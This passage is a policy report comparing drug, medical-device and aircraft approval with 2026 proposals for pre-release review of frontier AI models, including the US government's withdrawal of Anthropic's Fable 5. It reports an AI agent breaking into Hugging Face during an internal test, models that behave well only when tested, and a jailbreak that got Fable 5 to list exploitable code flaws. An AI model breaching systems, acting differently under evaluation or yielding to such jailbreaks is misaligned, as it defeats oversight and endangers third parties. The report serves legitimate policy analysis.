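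Peltzman estimated that patients lost $300 million to $400 million a year in benefits because drugs were missing from the market, plus about $50 million from weaker price competition. Even under pessimistic assumptions about how doctors prescribed, he estimated that patients saved at most about $139 million by avoiding ineffective drugs. He compared the net loss to a 5–10% tax on all prescriptions.

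The decline in new drugs is the stronger finding, although 15 years of data are little to base a forecast on and the thalidomide scandal may have made companies more cautious. The welfare estimate is weaker because it assumes that doctors and patients learn a drug's value by using it. If they never discover that a drug does nothing, demand stays high and the method counts the money wasted on it as a benefit. The welfare programmes' lists and other expert ratings partly address this objection. The article also leaves out the amendments' effect on safety, and Peltzman warned that its method was inadequate for unusually harmful or unusually beneficial drugs. He reported that his longer study covered those cases and found an even larger net loss. Unusual harm is the main reason to consider approval for AI, so the 5–10% figure is of little use in judging the case that matters most.

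The economists Grabowski and Vernon concluded in *Consumer Protection Regulation in Ethical Drugs* that regulation had made drug innovation riskier and more expensive, and that innovation had become more concentrated in large multinational companies. *Peltzman Revisited*, a much later working paper, estimated that the accelerated approval of Covid-19 vaccines in 2020 had "unprecedented net benefits". The vaccine makers still ran trials with tens of thousands of volunteers, so this case supports faster testing and review more than skipping tests. Others argue that approval increases demand by giving buyers confidence in new products, which would encourage companies to develop them.

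### Medical devices under stricter and lighter rules

The European Union and the United States have regulated the same medical devices differently, so the two systems can be compared more directly. *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality* (Grennan and Town, 2020) examines coronary stents, the small tubes that hold open a narrowed artery, from 2004 to 2013. In Europe, private bodies certified that a stent was safe. The FDA also required proof that it was effective, which usually meant a large randomised trial.

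| | Europe | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Stents available to a doctor, on average | 39 | 11 |
| When stents sold in both places arrived | 10 months earlier | 10 months later |
| Stents with a published trial | 20% of those sold only in Europe | 85% of those the FDA approved |
| Average number of patients in published trials | 280 | 1,313 |

The last two rows are consistent with the veto producing evidence that companies would not otherwise collect. The loss from the missing stents was also smaller than it appears from the first row, because the 81% of European stent models that never reached America accounted for only 23% of the stents European doctors used.

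To see whether the extra evidence was useful, Grennan and Town followed stents that were on sale in Europe while their makers ran trials for the FDA. European hospitals' use of these stents rose and became steadier as the trials went on. Use of stents without such trials did not change in either way. Hospitals seemed to learn almost nothing about quality from using a stent, because nobody systematically recorded how patients did with each one. This contradicts the assumption behind Peltzman's welfare estimate, at least for stents.

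In the study's model, the best policy would have required trials at least 16 to 17 months longer than Europe's, and American policy was statistically indistinguishable from the best. Europe would have lost 6.4% of the welfare it gained from stents if the FDA had relaxed its rules to the European level. If monitoring after sale could provide as much information as a trial at no extra cost, welfare would rise by 15–18%, partly because devices could go on sale sooner. Both regions tested for safety and differed in how much proof of effectiveness they required, so the study cannot show what would happen without safety tests.

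Lighter rules look better for older products. The FDA puts medical devices into three classes. Class III devices generally need full approval with clinical evidence, Class II devices usually need only a showing that they are similar to one already on sale, and Class I devices mostly need a registered factory. *Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers, 2025) compared 12 device types that the FDA moved from Class III to II, and 56 that it moved from II to I, with similar types whose rules stayed the same. After a move from III to II, patents and device submissions rose by at least 140%. The number of companies entering for the first time rose by 600%, though from a base of about one per device type every ten years. Moves from II to I cut the prices of related medical procedures by 32%.

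Serious injuries did not rise significantly after moves from Class III to Class II, although the estimates don't rule out an increase in hospitalisations. Serious injuries fell after moves from Class II to Class I. Rogers attributes much of this fall to liability, because companies lost a legal defence based on compliance with FDA rules. Large companies, which have more to lose in court, improved safety most.

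In *Comments on "Regulating the Innovators"*, a response to an earlier version of the paper, Fiedler questioned the injury figures. The FDA's database began to include reports from hospitals in 1991, distributors in 1993 and manufacturers in 1996, so comparisons across those years may partly measure changes in reporting. The 2025 version also examines serious events as a share of all reports, which should reduce this problem. Fiedler also doubted that the results would apply to other Class III devices, since the FDA had chosen unusual ones to reclassify.

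Rogers estimates that moving a type of device to a less strictly regulated class makes it less safe until the type has been on the market for about 30 years (Class III to II) or 63 years (Class II to I). These ages are rough, but the pattern makes sense because manufacturers know how older devices fail. Frontier models are new, so the stent study is the closer comparison, and its findings support more testing.

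### What an AI regulator would lack

Drug approval works partly because every pill of a given drug contains the same molecule, so the FDA can combine results from thousands of patients. Carpenter and Ezell point out that an AI model has no such fixed identity. A developer can retrain it slightly, and a customer can connect it to a web browser and a program that runs code. A regulator that required approval for every change would receive thousands of applications, but if it required none, its original approval would cover systems that nobody tested.

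The harms of AI are also less familiar than those of drugs. Toxicologists have studied liver damage for decades and can estimate its probability. An AI regulator may know of a danger but be unable to estimate its probability, which economists call Knightian uncertainty, or may not have thought of the danger at all. Carpenter and Ezell warn against assuming that the worst harm on record is the worst possible, and against imposing the strictest rule just because someone can imagine a disaster.

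A drug's side effects mostly harm the person who takes it, while an AI model can harm people who never used it. A model released in another country can help someone attack an American hospital, whereas a stent sold only in Germany will not injure a patient in Ohio. Unlike a rejected drug, a rejected model remains dangerous because thieves can copy it from the developer's computers. Carpenter and Ezell therefore ask whether a regulator would need to approve large training runs as well as releases.

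Finally, regulators may not know that a model exists. Drug companies register their trials, and insurers and pharmacists make it hard to sell an unknown medicine. *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Carpenter, 2024), an early draft of the argument, raised the possibility that many scattered groups would produce models that almost nobody could observe. Even known developers receive much less supervision than American banks, which are watched by more than 60,000 government examiners.

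### When approval could still work

Carpenter and Ezell do not rule out approval. It would be more practical if training costs kept the number of frontier developers small and regulators could detect large training runs through the data centres that host them. Inspectors would need access to the developer's tests, and the tests would have to measure recognised risks in a standard way. Other countries would need similar minimum rules, or development could move to wherever the rules were weakest. Cheaper training and easy modification of existing models would make approval harder.

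Carpenter and Ezell suggest that governments start with lighter measures, such as registration and incident reports, and learn from them. The FDA developed in this way, taking 56 years to go from removing bad drugs to requiring proof that drugs worked. Europe, which had been laxer about medicines, moved towards the American standard, so competition between countries did not always weaken the rules. But the American laws of 1938 and 1962 each followed a disaster, and Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge that the worst AI harms might leave no good opportunity to learn afterwards.

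### Whether AI has a trial endpoint

For some harms, such as wrong drug doses, an AI regulator could choose an endpoint as clear as those in medicine. It could then count a model's errors on far more test questions than a drug trial has patients.

Misuse is harder to measure. Suppose testers send a model 3,000 disguised requests for help with a weapon and all of them fail. The testers can then be 95% confident that fewer than one such request in 1,000 would succeed. The same calculation is useful for a drug that causes no liver failure in 3,000 trial patients, because future patients will mostly resemble them. But attackers' requests will not resemble a random sample of the testers' requests, because attackers keep searching until they find a wording that works. Once one of them posts it online, the success rate for everyone who copies it may be close to 100%.

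Drug regulators often accept a surrogate endpoint, a measurement that stands in for the outcome people care about. Tumour growth, for example, may stand in for survival. A model's score on a virology exam could similarly serve as a surrogate for its ability to help someone make a biological weapon. Researchers can check whether patients whose tumours shrink live longer, although they still argue about particular surrogates. They can't check exam scores in the same way because there is no record of AI-assisted pandemics to compare them with. A better test would be a randomised trial in which untrained volunteers attempt a harmless laboratory task, half with the model and half with only a search engine. That would measure the model's help directly, but only for one task and one kind of user, and the result could be out of date once the developer improved the model.

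Much AI testing is red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. Carpenter and Ezell compare it to the stress tests that regulators use on financial firms, which can only cover scenarios that someone has imagined. Before the 2008 crisis, such tests did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. AI test results can also mislead if the questions appeared in the training data, or if training taught the model to behave well in tests but not in ordinary use. A drug, by contrast, affects the liver the same way inside and outside a trial. Researchers may eventually overcome these problems by examining a model's internal workings, but Carpenter and Ezell considered it an open question whether such methods could reveal much about large models. They regard the lack of established indicators of catastrophic risk as perhaps the greatest obstacle to approval.

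A staged release would most resemble the phases of a drug trial, because it would show what happens when real people use the model. To learn much from it, a regulator would need records linking use of the model to later harm, and preferably a comparison group. European hospitals had no such records for stents, and they seem to have learned about stent quality from the trials run for the FDA and hardly at all from using the stents.

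## Aircraft certification and the 2026 proposals to copy it for AI

The Food and Drug Administration can rely on trials with thousands of patients, but no comparable trial can show how often a new airliner will fail. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) therefore has to judge the design. The people who understand the design best work for the manufacturer, so the FAA lets some of them do its checking. AI developers also know their products better than any regulator does. In June 2026, the AI developer Anthropic proposed a federal testing regime, which *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) compared to the FAA's.

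### Type certificates, production certificates and delegation

An aircraft manufacturer needs two main approvals. A type certificate covers the design of an aircraft and all its parts, and a production certificate allows the company to build copies of that design (Mark and Scher, *Governing AI R&D*, 2025). Accidents can stem from either design or production. The two 737 MAX crashes began with the design. In a later accident, in January 2024, a panel blew out of a 737 MAX 9 over Oregon because workers had left out four bolts that the design required.

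To get a type certificate, the manufacturer first agrees with the FAA which safety rules apply and how it will show that the design meets them. It then carries out analyses, ground tests and flight tests. The FAA or someone acting for it decides whether the results satisfy each rule, and the aircraft cannot carry passengers until the agency issues the certificate. If the company later changes the design, it can apply to amend the certificate, and the review focuses on what has changed. The FAA approved Boeing's 737 MAX this way in March 2017, about 50 years after the first 737.

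Every copy of an AI model's weights is identical, so an AI regulator would have little use for a production certificate. Amended certificates are more relevant because AI developers, like aircraft manufacturers, build new models from old ones, and someone has to decide which changes are big enough to examine.

The FAA has never had enough engineers to check every part. Under the system used for the 737 MAX, Boeing chose employees to judge on the agency's behalf whether designs met its rules, and they stayed on Boeing's payroll. About 1,500 people worked in this unit, supervised by an FAA office of about 45. The Boeing employees did most of the checking, and the FAA reviewed some of their work. The arrangement has a good record overall. Between February 2009 and January 2025, no crash involving a large US passenger airline killed more than one person.

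### What Boeing knew about the 737 MAX

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and Boeing mounted them further forward. This made the nose rise too easily in some steep manoeuvres. Boeing corrected the problem with software called MCAS, which tilted the horizontal tail to push the nose down. MCAS relied on a single sensor to measure the aircraft's angle to the oncoming air, so a fault in that sensor could set it off.

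In its first version, MCAS worked only in rare high-speed manoeuvres and moved the tail by at most 0.6 degrees. In 2016, Boeing's engineers extended it to low speeds, where it could repeatedly move the tail by 2.5 degrees. That March, Boeing asked the FAA officials responsible for pilot training to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and they agreed, believing it still worked only in the rare manoeuvres. Boeing's chief technical pilot discovered the change in a simulator in November. He wrote to a colleague that he had unknowingly lied to the regulators, but did not correct what he had told them. The FAA's report on pilot training, published in July 2017, did not mention MCAS.

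Boeing had a financial reason to keep training short. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per MAX if pilots moving from older 737s needed simulator training. Otherwise, they could switch after a short computer course.

Boeing also had evidence that pilots might not respond in time if MCAS malfunctioned. Its safety analysis assumed that a crew would react within about four seconds. In a 2012 simulator session, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing employees who acted for the FAA knew about this and did not report it to the agency.

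On 29 October 2018 a faulty sensor triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta. The software repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots tried to raise it, and all 189 people on board died. On 10 March 2019 a similar sequence killed 157 people on an Ethiopian Airlines flight. Other countries grounded the MAX first, and the FAA followed on 13 March. The aircraft remained grounded in the United States for 20 months.

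### The findings and the 2020 law

A panel of aviation authorities from several countries reported in October 2019 that Boeing had spread information about MCAS across so many documents and FAA teams that officials struggled to see its full effect. In September 2020, the US House transportation committee blamed Boeing's faulty assumptions, pressure to compete with Airbus and concealment of information, and called the FAA's oversight grossly insufficient. In 2021, Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to settle a charge of conspiring to defraud the FAA. Most of this was compensation to airlines, and about $244 million was a criminal penalty. A jury acquitted the technical pilot in 2022.

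Under rules Congress passed in December 2020, manufacturers must tell the FAA about safety-critical systems, including any that move the flight controls without a pilot's command. The FAA now individually approves the manufacturers' employees who act for it and assigns its own advisers to them, and managers may not pressure those employees. For new and critical features, the agency must check the assumptions about how pilots will behave before it delegates the rest of the work. Congress kept delegation because the FAA still needed the manufacturers' engineers.

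The case suggests that a regulator who relies on an applicant's information can miss risks the applicant understates. The FAA could have examined MCAS closely at any time, but it decided where to look partly from Boeing's account of what was new and dangerous, and Boeing had described MCAS as a minor addition. An AI regulator that chose which models to test based on developers' summaries of the models' capabilities could make the same mistake.

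However, the information gap only partly explains the FAA's mistakes. Some FAA staff knew that MCAS had changed, but the officials deciding on pilot training did not. After the first crash, the agency estimated that the MAX could have as many as 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime if Boeing left the software unchanged. The FAA then had the information it needed, but it made the bad decision to let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix.

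### Anthropic's framework

Anthropic (2026) published its Advanced AI Framework in June, mainly for the US federal government. Its proposed rules would cover a developer whose models take more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train, if it also earns over $500 million a year from AI or spends over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A start-up that spent $900 million on a powerful model and had no revenue would therefore be exempt. Anthropic suggests that the training threshold may eventually have to be replaced by one based on capability, since dangerous models may become cheaper to train.

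The rules cover four risks: biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control of AI systems, and automated research that could speed up the other three. A developer would have to test for each one and publish a safety framework explaining how it evaluates the risks and decides what to release. It would also have to publish a risk report at least every six months, and a "system card" summarizing test results when it released a materially more capable or less protected model. It would have to report serious incidents to the government within 15 days.

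Anthropic does not think self-assessment is enough, so its proposal would also require developers to regularly use an outside evaluator with no financial interest in them. The evaluator would see the unredacted reports, work with the most capable models, and publish a review stating where it disagreed. Anthropic suggests that the government rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random in high-stakes cases, since developers might otherwise look for the most lenient. A common industry fund could pay evaluators so that, unlike Boeing's delegates, who were its employees, they would not depend on the company they were examining.

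On blocking a release, Anthropic offers options instead of a single recommendation. An agency would look for four violations:

- required reports or evaluations are missing;
- the evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest;
- the evaluator had too little time or access;
- the developer's assessment or the outside evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophe even with safeguards in place.

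The agency could then seek fines, bar the developer from releasing more models until it corrected the violation, or in extreme cases restrict a model already in use.

An airliner cannot enter service until the FAA approves it. Under Anthropic's framework, a developer could release a model without approval, and the agency could stop it only if it found a violation. Despite the comparison with aviation, the framework is closer to compulsory disclosure and a quality standard than to prior approval, by this report's definitions.

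Anthropic also lists ways to prevent a government from abusing the power. The agency might have to sue instead of acting on its own authority, though it could get fast or provisional orders in an emergency. It would have to treat equally capable models alike, and developers could appeal quickly to a court. Another option would let the agency act only on the four violations, not on its own assessment of the risk.

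That last safeguard would make it harder for officials to punish a company they dislike, but it would also recreate the FAA's problem by law. Suppose a developer and its evaluator both conclude that a model cannot help anyone attack a power grid, and government scientists then find that it can. The agency could not block the model based on that finding alone. It would have to show that the evaluator lacked time, access or qualifications, or persuade the evaluator to change its conclusion. The 2020 reform did the opposite in aviation by requiring the FAA to check more of the critical assumptions itself.

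Anthropic has commercial reasons to want such a law. It already does much of what the framework would require, so rivals that do less would face larger new costs, and a rule for everyone would make caution less of a competitive disadvantage. It also has reason to fear official discretion, since the federal government forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June.

In the autumn, Anthropic showed members of Congress a draft bill that would strictly limit when the government could block a model. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the model would have to pose a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to order the block, and no other part of the government could suspend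 a model. The bill would also override some state laws, which Anthropic had opposed in the June framework unless the federal rules were at least as rigorous as the strongest measures it was proposing. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the bill "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the main bill in the House.

### OpenAI's blueprint

OpenAI published its proposal about a week before Anthropic's. It would require developers to submit models before release to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's body for testing AI models. CAISI could not block a release, though, and if it missed a deadline, the developer could release the model without the results. The proposal goes further than Executive Order 14409, which made pre-release review voluntary, but Khan points out that the requirement will be weak if CAISI lacks the capacity to keep up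 with submissions.

Suppose the deadline is 30 days, a full evaluation occupies one team for 30 days, and CAISI has two teams. If five companies each submit a model in the same month, three of the models can go on sale without an evaluation. The American drug law of 1938 had a similar deadline, but it let officials refuse a product before the deadline passed.

An evaluation without a veto could still be useful. A bad result would be a warning to customers and might support a lawsuit, and OpenAI's blueprint would not give developers blanket immunity for severe harms. The blueprint also includes annual outside audits and links evaluation to government purchasing. But Khan notes that the audits would check whether a company had followed its own framework, not whether its public report was complete or its redactions justified. She also found no definition of "severe risk", though several of the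 duties depend on that term. There is no agreed way to measure two of the main dangers, loss of control and AI that speeds up its own development. OpenAI wants CAISI to develop methods with the companies it would measure.

OpenAI would benefit most directly from the part that replaces state laws with a single federal regime. Khan warns that Congress could override the state laws quickly, while the tests and the auditing profession would take years to build, so for a time neither set of rules would work. She also argues that focusing on catastrophic risks leaves out privacy, fraud and discrimination, which account for much of the everyday cost of regulation for a company selling AI products. She considers the narrow focus defensible and also convenient for OpenAI.

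### Third Way's case for mandatory vetting

Third Way, a think tank that does not sell AI models, proposes a rule closer to aviation's. *Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026), its August 2026 memo, proposes that every frontier model pass a review before release and that any model that fails stay off the market. Defenders of critical infrastructure could have access first. Decisions to block a model would have time limits, and the government would publish as much of its reasoning as it safely could.

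Sexton leaves open who should do the vetting. CAISI could use classified intelligence and has a clear line of authority, but it might be slow, and the White House could interfere. The alternative is to license private companies, known as Independent Verification Organizations, which are also the subject of a California law. These companies would be further from politics, but they would find classified information harder to obtain, and because developers would pay them, they might approve models without real scrutiny.

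Sexton's strongest evidence is that the government has already restricted a model without a statute. On 12 June it used an export-control directive to cut off Anthropic's Fable 5 after another company reported a way around the model's safeguards. It later lifted the restrictions without explaining what had changed, and it took no similar action against an OpenAI model that Sexton considers comparable. He concludes that the White House already has a veto in practice, and that a law would make its use more predictable.

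| | Who checks | Who can stop a release | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAA type certificate | FAA staff and the manufacturer's delegated employees | The FAA | The aircraft stays grounded |
| Anthropic's framework | Outside evaluators | An agency, possibly only through a court | The model goes on sale |
| OpenAI's blueprint | CAISI | Not the evaluator | The model goes on sale after the deadline |
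| Third Way's memo | CAISI or licensed verifiers | The vetting system | The model waits |
| FRONTIER Act | Licensed verifiers | The Commerce Secretary, by emergency order | The model goes on sale |

### Bills in Congress

Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the main House bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July 2026. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists it as pending in the Energy and Commerce Committee. It covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times Anthropic's threshold. Under the bill's text (Representative Trahan's office, *The FRONTIER Act*, 2026), licensed verifiers would assess whether a very large developer's safety framework, governance and risk monitoring were adequate. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Secretary, who could suspend the model's development, release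 or internal use. Sexton objects that the bill doesn't require anyone to decide before a model's public release whether to block it.

As introduced, the bill would stop states from imposing new transparency, auditing and incident-reporting duties on developers. But on 19 November Trahan released an outline that would preserve stricter state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), though the full text had not followed by the end of the month. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a report that Trahan may proceed without Obernolte.

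The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced the same day, deals with models already in use. The Homeland Security Department could order a company to slow or shut down a system after a serious incident, and defying an emergency order could cost $20 million a day. Two days before the bill was introduced, OpenAI disclosed that an agent built on its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face during an internal test. The bill would not have applied to that break-in because, as Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out, it excludes incidents in structured testing and covers only systems offered to others. The bill remains in committee.

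Members of Congress had already proposed compulsory testing before release prior to 2026. In 2024 a bipartisan group proposed an AI Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department, according to Senator Hassan's office's *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal later proposed that the Energy Department test any model above a computing threshold before it went on the market, as Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reported. A July 2026 text from Senator Warner's office defines a frontier model by whether it performs well at dangerous tasks, or would after modification, instead of using a computing threshold. It would also set up a risk board at the government's standards institute. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would pause advanced AI development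 until a new federal agency existed, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

In September 2026 senators from both parties discussed a legal duty of care for AI developers. Under the proposal, the Commerce Secretary could have demanded proof that a company was taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). The draft would also have let the government block unsafe models and overridden state laws, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). In a letter published by ARI (2026), consumer and safety groups asked the Senate to go further, with binding government standards, compulsory independent audits, and a continued right for states to add their own rules. The talks had stalled by 29 September,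 according to Everett and Gold's *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026).

None of these bills had become law by early December. Any not passed before the current Congress ends in January 2027 will have to be reintroduced. Democrats will then control both chambers. Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, has said he hopes the parties can agree on catastrophic risk, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*. President Trump can still veto a bill, and AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) describes him as hostile to anything that might hinder the industry.

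### Whether a model is more like speech than an aircraft

Daniel Castro of the Center for Data Innovation, which belongs to a think tank whose donors include large technology companies, rejects the comparison with drugs and aircraft. In *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety*, he argues that models are information products, closer to software or publishing. American law punishes fraud and defamation after publication but does not make authors ask permission first, and he would treat models the same way.

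The comparison works well for a chatbot that writes an essay, but it is less convincing for an agent that runs programs and can break into another company's computers. MCAS was also software, and the FAA reviewed it because it moved the tail of an aircraft. Punishing a developer after the event would also do little if the damage exceeded what the developer could pay.

American courts may still have to decide how much of a model counts as speech. A prior restraint is a government order or licensing rule that blocks communication before it happens, and courts are much more suspicious of it than of punishment afterwards. When the government tried to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers in 1971, it lost because it could not show that publication would surely cause direct, immediate and irreparable harm. In 1979, a federal court did stop a magazine from printing an article on how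 a hydrogen bomb works, but the government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar material.

The closest software case concerned Daniel Bernstein, who needed an export licence to publish an encryption program called Snuffle. Courts treated the source code as speech because programmers use it to share ideas with each other. Mark and Scher infer that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms used to train a model, which engineers write and discuss, but not the model's weights, which only instruct a machine. They expect the amendment to protect text that people produce with a model. The Bernstein ruling does not bind other courts, and the Supreme Court has not settled the question.

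If a court treated releasing a model as speech, a licensing rule could still survive. Unless the rule had nothing to do with what the model communicated, it would need clear standards, prompt decisions and access to a judge, and the government would have to justify each refusal. A rule aimed at particular content would face a stricter test and would have to be narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. The government might meet that test if it refused a model for giving usable instructions for a biological weapon, but almost certainly not if it refused one for spreading "misinformation".

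An agency can refuse to approve a drug or an aircraft simply because the evidence is inadequate. If an AI model counts as speech, the government might instead have to justify a refusal by proving that the model is dangerous, even though the developer holds most of the evidence. A law that makes the agency persuade a judge, as Anthropic's draft bill does, would be easier to defend in court but would give up much of the advantage of prior approval.

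Mark and Scher, who favour approval rules, predict that such rules would probably survive a First Amendment challenge. They see slow administrative procedure as the larger obstacle. An agency would also need explicit authority from Congress to require approval, since courts are unlikely to find that power in an old statute.

### Delay and foreign models

Castro notes that the FAA takes five to nine years to review a new aircraft. A developer that replaces its best model every six months would do so ten times during a five-year review, so requiring one would amount to a ban. Supporters of approval therefore have to design a much faster review. But shorter reviews allow less testing, and even five years of work on the 737 MAX did not reveal the problem with MCAS.

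Castro also argues that foreign developers would keep releasing models, and Americans could download their published weights. Sexton's rule would apply to any company releasing a frontier model in the United States, so it would cover foreign companies selling a service there but not weights posted on a foreign website. This gap matters less the further those models are behind American ones. If they are a year behind, a domestic rule would still give hospitals and software companies a year to prepare.

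Castro's alternative to approval is to give CAISI more money, continue voluntary testing and repair the insecure software that makes AI-assisted attacks possible. Sexton also wants a larger CAISI, so the two disagree mostly about what should happen after a bad test result.

### Protection for incumbents

Smith (2024) argued in *Licensing Frontier AI Development* that licences might be worthwhile, but warned that complex licensing rules could lock in a handful of powerful companies. A fixed cost takes up a larger share of a smaller competitor's revenue. If compliance costs $20 million a year, a company with $500 million in revenue spends 4% of it, while one with $50 billion spends 0.04%.

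Thresholds such as Anthropic's are meant to solve this by exempting small developers. Khan replies that audits and evaluations would still hold back start-ups trying to join the leading developers. Raising the threshold would help new companies but leave a larger number of dangerous models unexamined. Charging fees in proportion to revenue would be better, because the largest developers would pay for most of the testing. Anthropic's proposed industry fund could work this way, although Anthropic does not specify how much each company should contribute.

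### Staff and money

Smith also noted that most machine-learning experts worked in industry and universities, not in the federal government. CAISI's budget was still only $15 million when Sexton wrote in August 2026. He wants Congress to provide at least $100 million a year, whether CAISI does the testing or licenses private companies to do it.

The small number of developers makes government testing more manageable. Khan counts roughly five frontier laboratories and suggests that government testers could be faster and more independent than an auditing industry that does not yet exist. A budget of $100 million would give CAISI about $20 million for each laboratory. CAISI would have to recruit from the companies it tests and offer salaries close enough to theirs to keep its staff. The FAA had been hiring aviation engineers for more than half a century when it reviewed the Boeing 737 MAX, and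 it still relied on Boeing's engineers.

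## The US government's pre-release review of AI models in 2026

During 2026, the White House and the Commerce Department limited access to four advanced AI models, although Congress had passed no statute on AI releases. President Trump also signed an order that year setting up a pre-release review, which the order describes as voluntary.

### The refusal over Claude Mythos Preview

The first model was Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had chosen to offer only to selected partners because it was so good at finding flaws in software. The partners used it to find and repair flaws in their own systems, under a programme called Project Glasswing. When Anthropic wanted to add more companies in the spring, the White House refused and Anthropic complied, according to the blogger thezvi in *The AI Ad-Hoc Prior Restraint Era Begins*. It was unclear whether the government had the legal power to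 stop the company. The European Union had been pressing Anthropic to include important European firms. US officials may have been worried about security or wanted to put pressure on Europe, but the post is based on press reports and gives no official explanation.

The policy analyst Neil Chilson thought the refusal itself did little harm but set a bad precedent. In his view, informal decisions favour well-connected companies and can be worse than formal rules.

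The government also had a formal but weaker arrangement. By early May, Google, Microsoft and xAI had joined Anthropic and OpenAI in agreeing to let CAISI test their models. The tests were for information only, so a developer could release a model even after a bad result. However, as thezvi pointed out, officials could use a bad result as grounds for stopping a release by other means.

### Executive Order 14409

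Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. A draft in May had a 90-day window for government access, which the final version cut to at most 30 days. The order gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to design the review. The NSA is the Pentagon's electronic intelligence agency, and CISA helps to defend civilian networks. The text, published as the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, describes the following process:

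1. Officials write classified tests of a model's ability to carry out advanced cyber operations. They also set the threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer that is working on a model can ask the government whether it meets the threshold.
3. The Director of the NSA decides, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and, where appropriate, other defence officials.
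4. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before offering the model to other "trusted partners". The government must protect the developer's secrets.
5. The developer and the government choose the trusted partners together, so that organisations such as power companies can strengthen their systems early.

The process has no step at which officials approve or refuse a release, and it has no fixed end. The 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, so a developer that gave the government access on 1 September could bring in partners on 1 October. The order does not limit how long those partners may have the model before the public release.

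The designation depends only on cyber capabilities. A model that could guide an amateur through making a dangerous biological virus, but was poor at hacking, would not qualify. The order doesn't mention CAISI. The Commerce Department takes part only through CAISI's parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which the designers of the review must consult.

The order also states that its section on frontier models does not authorise mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits. The White House repeated this in its fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. But this limit applies only to that section. Another clause preserves every power that agencies already have by law, and the Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days later.

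### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to customers worldwide, with safeguards against its use for cyberattacks. Amazon researchers then got the model to provide information on how to conduct an attack, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, a timeline from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Amazon took its concerns to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who already knew about the earlier Mythos model because large banks planned to use it, according to Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle*. An unnamed official told Axios that the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release.

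Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June. It barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's employees, from using Fable 5 or a related, more powerful model, Mythos 5, whether they were inside or outside the United States. Sources told Axios that the company had 90 minutes to take the models down.

Export controls usually stop goods and technology from going abroad, but American law can also treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export. Anthropic explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that officials knew this would happen and wanted to keep the model from Americans too. That claim about their motives is an inference, but it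 fits the unnamed official's remark that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own systems.

The government and Anthropic disagreed about how serious the problem was. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic wrote that the letter gave no details and that officials had described the evidence only verbally. The company understood that someone had bypassed Fable's safeguards (a "jailbreak") by asking it to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws. Anthropic reviewed a demonstration that had turned up a few minor, already known flaws, and said that other companies' models could find the same ones.

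Safeguards have trouble with requests like this because programmers ask for such repairs every day, but an attacker can use the same list of flaws to break in. Anthropic accepted that narrow jailbreaks were probably unavoidable, but argued that withdrawing a model because of one would stop nearly all new releases if the government applied the same standard to every company. Anthropic had a large commercial interest in this conclusion, and the government had not published its evidence, so outsiders could not tell who was right. If Anthropic was right about the other models, withdrawing Fable 5 would have protected very little, because attackers could have switched to one of them.

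The government's motives were also harder to judge because it was already in a dispute with Anthropic. In February the Pentagon had labelled the company a "supply-chain risk" after Anthropic refused to supply a model without restrictions on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. A published standard would have let outsiders check whether officials were treating Anthropic like other developers.

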